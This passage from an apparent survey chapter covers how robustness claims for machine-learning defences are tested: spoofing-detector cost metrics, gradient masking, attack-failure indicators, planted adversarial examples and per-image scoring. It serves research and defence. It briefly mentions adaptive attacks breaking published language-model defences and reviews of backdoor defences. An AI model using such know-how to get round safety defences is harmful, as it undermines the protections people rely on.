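P_miss is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects at threshold τ, and P_fa is the share of fake speech it accepts. A "miss" here is rejected genuine speech, whereas NIST uses the word for an undetected attack. π is the assumed share of fakes among all attempts, and C_miss and C_fa are the costs of the two errors. The organisers set π to 0.05, C_miss to 1 and C_fa to 10. They used the lowest cost across all thresholds, divided by 0.5, which is the cost of accepting everything.

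For the hypothetical signature verifier, with the forgeries as the fakes, the formula gives a cost of 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.219 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.172 at 0.6 and 0.203 at 0.7. Dividing the lowest of these costs, 0.172, by 0.5 gives a final score of 0.344. The scoring layer gets the same score, because subtracting 0.2 from everything moves the best threshold but doesn't change the cost there. A team therefore can't improve its score by moving the threshold.

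A bank, however, has to choose its threshold before it knows which signatures are forged. The lowest cost uses the best threshold, picked after the results are known, so it measures how well a detector separates genuine samples from fakes but not whether its developers set the threshold sensibly. A full report also needs the cost at the threshold they chose.

The earlier rounds in 2019 and 2021 used a more elaborate "tandem" cost, which also accounted for a speaker verifier working alongside the detector. A fake that gets past the detector does no harm if the verifier then rejects it for sounding like the wrong person.

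### Image classifiers that ignore real changes

Image classifiers can also be too sensitive or too invariant. The usual small-change test shows only whether a model is too sensitive. A model is too invariant if it keeps its answer when the image has changed enough to need a different one, as with the altered 3 of Tang and colleagues.

A standard robustness test can reward excessive invariance. Suppose a handwritten 3 has white strokes (1) on a black background (0), and the L∞ budget is 0.4. An attacker can draw two new strokes at brightness 0.4 to close the 3 into an 8, and dim the original strokes to 0.6. The new strokes are then two-thirds as bright as the old ones, and many people would read the figure as an 8.

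A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 would remove the new strokes, restore the old ones and output "3". No change within the budget could affect its output, so one could prove it robust on this image. The test would count a classifier as broken if it labelled the image "8", as those people would, because the test keeps "3" as the correct label for every image within the budget.

If a change within the test's budget makes people read another digit as an 8, no classifier can both keep its original answer, as the test requires, and agree with those people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this conflict arises with real defences. They altered images within the budgets for which models had been adversarially trained or certified, and asked people to label the results.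 The models kept their original answers on images that people now labelled differently. Training a model to resist small changes also made it worse at noticing those that altered the correct label. A certificate can't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is still right.

This is a serious objection to large budgets on simple images. It is weaker for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which rarely lets an attacker make a cat look like a dog to a person. Measuring invariance also takes more work than running PGD, because somebody has to decide what the altered image shows.

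For signatures, the two failures correspond roughly to the verifier's two errors. A verifier that is too sensitive rejects a genuine signature because of a speck or a slight tremor, while one that is too invariant accepts a skilled forgery, which may differ from the real signature only in small details. Designers who train a verifier to ignore small changes therefore need to test it on careful imitations as well as on altered genuine signatures.

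### When one error matters more

One objection to testing both errors equally is that it wastes effort, because they are seldom equally harmful. Ngan and colleagues give two examples. At an automated passport gate, nearly everyone is honest and false alarms create queues, so an operator may want to limit those first. For access to a bank account, fraud is expensive and customers can put up with a second attempt, so limiting missed attacks may matter more. Biggio and colleagues scored their spam filters only at settings that misfiled at most 10% of legitimate mail, because losing a legitimate email is much worse than seeing a spam message.

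Under the cost formula, the hypothetical signature verifier had its lowest cost at a threshold of 0.6 when 5% of signatures were forged and accepting a forgery was ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine signature. If only one signature in 1,000 is forged, the cost at 0.5 is 0.024, lower than at 0.6 or 0.7. Accepting every signature would cost even less, 0.01, so under these assumptions the bank would be better off without the verifier. If accepting a forgery is 1,000 times as bad, 0.7 becomes the best of the three thresholds. Different assumptions can reverse the ranking of two defences, so researchers need to state theirs.

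This justifies putting more effort into one error, but not leaving the other out. Biggio and colleagues could favour legitimate email because they had measured how much of it each filter lost. A bank may accept 15% false rejections to keep out forgers, but it needs to know the figure to make that choice. Researchers who test only one error under attack can report honestly by stating which attack they ran and why, giving the other error rate without an attack at the same threshold, and limiting their claim to the error they tested.

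Such a declaration also has to match the experiment. Massoli and colleagues wrote that false acceptances are the greater threat in access control and that researchers should study verifiers at very low false-acceptance rates. But they ran their attacks at the equal error rate, where about 4% of impostors get in without any attack. At a stricter threshold, impersonation would have succeeded less often and evasion more often, so their figures of 92.8% and 18.9% don't apply to the access-control setting they described.

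## Checks for a failed attack and how widely they are used

A carefully matched pair of error rates is still wrong if the attack used didn't work properly. Researchers have developed several ways to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was faulty.

### Five symptoms of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that a working gradient attack should not produce:

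- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** PGD can take the same step as FGM and then keep improving. If FGM breaks more images, PGD has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** An attacker who has the whole model can do everything that an attacker who sees only the outputs can do.
- **Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success.** Without a budget, an attacker can simply replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
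- **Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. An attack that follows the gradient should find any error that blind sampling can find.
- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

Each symptom contradicts something that must be true of a good attack, so a single one is strong evidence that the attack needs fixing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers used on voting data, gives an example in which Auto-PGD's success on one network did not rise steadily with the budget. The cause was the rounding of large logits, which often made the models' output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A modified version of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss solved the problem.

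*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Gradient masking can also depend on the perturbation budget. Against another model in the same tests, attacks using its true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, but at 16/255 an approximate gradient sometimes worked better.

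Some of these checks are easy to automate. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), RobustBench shows a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. The warning therefore covers only one of the five symptoms, which may be why it did not appear for the MeanSparse entries.

### A defence that passes all five

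Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but many researchers used it as a pass-or-fail test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and presents a counterexample.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers. The network learns how strong the noise should be during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained such networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked them with ten steps of PGD, first using one random draw for each gradient and then averaging over 25 draws (EOT). These are the accuracies for an L∞ budget of 4/255, with noise on the weights:

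| Model | No attack | FGM | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| One noise level per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One noise level per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One noise level per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

With a single draw, the noise seems to add about 10 points of robust accuracy. With 25 draws, the noisy models are less robust than the model without noise in all 16 comparisons, by 1.1 to 8.3 points. The comparisons covered two budgets and two types of network. The noise did improve accuracy on unaltered images, but not robustness as claimed.

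PGD beats FGM in every row, so the first symptom is absent. For the other four, Popovic and colleagues rely on the defence's original paper, which reported none of them. The noise probably produces none of the symptoms because it weakens all the attacks at once. With noisy gradients, a many-step attack still beats a one-step attack, and a larger budget still helps. Carlini and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail, so a black-box attack won't expose this kind of masking either.

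Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the checklist, and say that even the longer list may miss some cases.

Researchers still take lower success rates for black-box attacks than for gradient attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) draws this conclusion from rates of 24.3% and 18.7% for two black-box attacks and 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient attacks. But the black-box attacks were limited to 5,000 and 3,000 queries. On images, Carlini and colleagues consider it normal for such attacks to need more than 100,000. Stopping a black-box attack early can easily make it look weaker than a white-box attack.

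*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* is more careful. Its defence kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The paper treats the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are useful, but randomness could also explain the difference by weakening Square Attack. The paper also runs transfer attacks and acknowledges that a stronger adaptive attack might lower the defence's measured accuracy.

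### Six indicators from inside the attack

The five symptoms compare the results of finished attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead record what happens during the search, and turn each common fault into a yes-or-no indicator:

| Indicator | When it fires | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, across 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
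| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that fails | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model that the attack used but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

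The indicator for incomplete optimisation triggers if the best loss improves noticeably in the last ten steps, meaning by at least 1% of its total improvement over the run. For example, if the loss improved by 10 in total and by 0.3 in the last ten steps, the share is 3%, so the indicator triggers.

Silent success is purely a programming fault. PGD can step onto an adversarial example and then off it again, and code that returns only the last point discards that example. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

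The evaluator checks gradients and stability on ten images before running the attack, since a fault in either would make the full run pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has found a problem, the evaluator tries it with an unlimited budget on ten images.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, six of them chosen because their published evaluations were known to be wrong. They used 100 test images for each:

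| Defence | Main indicators that fired | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
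| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired for two models whose evaluations were sound, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. Two indicators still fired on k-Winners-Take-All after the corrections. These warnings were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's robust accuracy to below 1%.

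These checks are still needed with stronger automatic attacks. On deep neural rejection, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 2% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 20% with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. This defence gives unfamiliar inputs nearly equal class scores, so the ratio's denominator becomes tiny and the loss stops being useful.

The researchers then used Auto-PGD to test six robust image classifiers from leading conferences. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they didn't run a stronger attack on these models and the experiment can't show whether the published figures were too high. An attack may also get stuck far from the original image and still work well within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

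Pintor and colleagues tested more than 15 models, including two malware detectors and a model that recognises spoken keywords. They compare the method to software testing, which can reveal known faults but can't show that a program has none.

Signs that an attack's search worked properly are also a poor measure of how robust a model is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images per model. Adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the models better. The study used one small network and one simple dataset, but its result is unsurprising, since these curves mostly describe how smoothly the attack runs.

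### Planting an adversarial example

The most direct way to test a search is to hide something and see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by changing only the last layer of the defended network. For each test image, the evaluator:

1. generates many random points well inside the perturbation budget and one or more points exactly at its edge;
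2. passes them all through the network up to its second-to-last layer;
3. trains a new last layer to give the original image and the inner points one label and the edge points another;
4. runs the original attack on the altered network.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each edge point is a known adversarial example. If it can't, the evaluator skips the image. The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that hindered the attack's gradients is still there. The evaluator also rescales the new layer to match the original range of logits, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

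The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries, to see how hard the test is. If random guessing scores 90%, a score of 96% is weak evidence that the attack works.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the edge points must be ones the detector accepts. A weak attack that ignores the detector can pass this version, because a detector tuned for another task may hardly ever reject anything. In the second, the attack must find a point that the detector rejects, which is difficult for an attack that ignores the detector.

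Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it on 11. Two of these 11 had not been broken before:

- One defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, had reported 60.15% robust accuracy. Its attack scored only 4% on the test. The evaluation code had left some of the network's internal averages free to change during the attack. After the researchers froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.
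- A detector by Yang and colleagues had reported 99%. Its attack ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. An attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 99%, and left the defence with less than 12% accuracy.

The two evaluations that wrongly passed show the test's limits. In one, the attack worked but was set to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected images the model had misclassified. The test missed this mistake because the planted networks always classify the original images correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to reveal anything.

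The evaluator controls how hard the test is, partly by choosing how close the new decision boundary lies to the edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack passes or clearly can't. On one defence, three attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks scored lower on it, while the strongest kept scoring 100%. Passing proves nothing if the designer eased the test until a weak attack could pass, so the score for random guessing should always appear next to the attack's.

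All 13 original evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the experiment shows that the test catches most bad evaluations but gives less evidence of how often it would reject a good one. Four of the attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. A stronger attack may exist in those cases, but a test can also be so hard that it underrates a good attack.

An evaluator could use the same idea and plant an accepted point near each forgery before reporting that no forgery got past a signature verifier. Hafemann and colleagues' two gradient-free attacks got no random forgeries accepted by SigNet with the RBF classifier, although C&W succeeded on most of them. Planted points would have shown whether the two attacks could find an accepted point when one existed. The test assumes a linear last layer, so it would need adapting.

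### The 2019 guidelines as a procedure

Carlini and colleagues' guidelines cover the whole evaluation, from choosing the threat model to publishing the code. They wrote them as a checklist, which becomes this procedure when put in working order:

1. **State the threat model**, and justify the budget.
2. **Measure accuracy without an attack.** If the defence can refuse inputs, plot how accuracy on ordinary inputs changes as it refuses more of them.
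3. **Try the attack on easier targets.** It should break the same model without the defence. If the defence is random, fix the randomness, make sure the attack works, and then bring the randomness back gradually. Test a newly invented attack on models already known to be weak.
4. **Design an adaptive attack.** Work out why existing attacks might fail on this defence and change the loss or the gradients to suit. Attack the complete system, including any preprocessing.
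5. **Run it until more effort stops helping.** Doubling the number of steps should not break more images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, but some defences have needed a million. Use at least ten random starting points at least once.
6. **Cross-check with different kinds of attack.** Include one that sees only the model's scores, one that sees only its final answer, one that uses adversarial examples made for a similar undefended model, and 10,000 or more random changes per image. Two versions of PGD count as one attack.
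7. **Raise the budget until the attack always succeeds**, and plot accuracy against the budget. For attacks with no limit, report how large the changes were, since the success rate should be 100%.
8. **Score each input by the attack that works best on it.**
9. **Publish the code, the trained model and every setting.** Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did testing them.

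Parametric noise injection passes the checks for the five symptoms but would probably fail the full guidelines, which also include averaging over a defence's randomness.

Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not. They also ask readers not to use the list to judge whether someone else's evaluation is good enough. A reviewer who ticks off nine items can easily miss that the attack in step 4 targeted the wrong part of the defence.

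### Scoring each image by its best attack

Step 8 is simple but can change a result more than any other step. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on three images that the model classifies correctly:

| Image | FGM | PGD | C&W | Best attack for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| B | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
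| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Averaging the three attacks gives 78% accuracy, and reporting only the strongest gives 67%. But an attacker can try all three on each image, so the model is robust on at most 33% of images.

Averaging is also flawed because adding a useless attack raises the average. Without FGM, the average would be 67%. A designer could add ten more attacks that never work and report over 90%, although the model would be just as vulnerable.

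In symbols, with c(x′) equal to 1 if the model classifies x′ correctly and 0 if not, the per-image score is

robust accuracy = average over inputs x of [ minimum over attacks a of c(a(x)) ].

Using the strongest single attack means averaging accuracy over all images for each attack, then taking the lowest average. AutoAttack follows the per-image rule, which takes the minimum for each image before averaging. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure, but nobody knows in advance when it won't. Their per-image rule also avoids the common claim that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another, which means little if one of those attacks is weak. For a biometric system, the evaluator has to apply the rule separately to each of the two errors.

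### Good practice has spread faster than good results

Adaptive testing had gone from rare to routine by 2020. The shares that Tramèr and colleagues estimated indicate this trend but aren't precise for the whole field, because they come from small groups of defences that researchers had collected to attack. Sharing code had also become normal. Every team in the 2020 group had published its code or supplied it on request.

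All thirteen evaluations were nevertheless wrong. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to show this, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without asking whether it suited their own. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier attack papers, including by implication some of their own, for describing only the final successful attack and not how it was found.

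Their overview groups the thirteen cases by lesson, with some cases in several groups. In seven, the lesson was to attack the whole defence or something close to it. In five, the loss was a poor guide to whether the attack had succeeded, and in five the evaluator needed a different search method or better settings. A checklist can remind a designer to run more steps, but noticing that the loss is a poor guide to success requires understanding the defence.

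The same problems appear in the neighbouring field of defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a model. *SoK* (2025) reviews 183 papers and finds outdated attacks, easy datasets and weak threat models. It concludes that the papers may substantially overestimate how well the defences work.

A recent privacy study gives more detailed numbers. In a model inversion attack, someone who has a trained face classifier uses it to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, published in October, point out that designers of defences usually test them with a standard attack and its published settings. They replaced the loss, raised the learning rate tenfold, and kept everything else the same. The table shows how often a separate classifier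 recognised the right person in the reconstructed faces, on a collection called FaceScrub:

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The increases ranged from 1.16 times for BiDO to 6.59 times for NegLS. Trap-MID's apparent protection shrank from 42 points to fewer than 10. However, TL-DMI still halved the leak, and NegLS still reduced it by 28 points compared with no defence. Only one of the 13 models was unaffected. Its designers had built it as an experimental tool rather than a practical defence, and had deliberately given up robustness to adversarial examples.

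The choice of classifier that judges the faces also mattered. When Smith and colleagues used an adversarially trained judge on the same images from the standard attack, the score for one adversarially trained model rose from 43.0% to 90.1%, while the score for the undefended model fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. Even a perfect attack can therefore give a misleading score if the measure of success is unreliable. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct and suggest using more than one.

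*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive testing raised attack success above 90% for most of twelve published language-model defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the twelve.

### Whether defences face an unfair standard

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a position paper from May, Zhang (2026) argues that defence papers are held to a higher standard than attack papers. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across many models, datasets and attackers without losing much accuracy or speed. A defence paper's central claim can also be refuted years later, whereas an attack that worked once remains a valid result. Zhang thinks this pushes researchers towards attacks and leaves too few usable defences.

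To show the imbalance, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The gap was widest at security conferences and journals, with 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while machine-learning venues were nearly balanced. The totals depend heavily on which reviews were included. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 on defences, and one review of certified robustness cites 162 defence papers and 19 on attacks. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how the reviewers chose to present their fields. The counts also don't show whether more defence papers would have made anything safer, and Zhang accepts that in some areas the bottleneck may be deploying existing defences.

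Attackers and defenders face different standards of proof mostly because one input change that fools the model refutes a robustness claim, while no number of failed attacks can prove one. Relaxing the standard for defenders would not make a reported robustness figure more accurate, and a bank that relied on the figure would still face attackers who can try any method.

Designers control how much they claim, and critics have to stay within the stated threat model. Nobody can run every possible attack, but the planted-example test lightens the burden on designers by letting them show that the attack they ran finds adversarial examples in the same network when they exist. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. An error in the proof removes the reason to believe the theorem but doesn't make it false.

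Zhang's complaint is stronger when attack papers make claims about real-world danger. Some attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's updates, for instance, work best when each update is based on a single example, which is far from normal practice. Smith and colleagues' attacker has the complete model, plenty of additional data and a generator of realistic faces. An attack with this access can refute a defence that claimed to withstand such an attacker, but showing that the people in a company's training data are at risk would take further evidence that a real attacker could get the same access.
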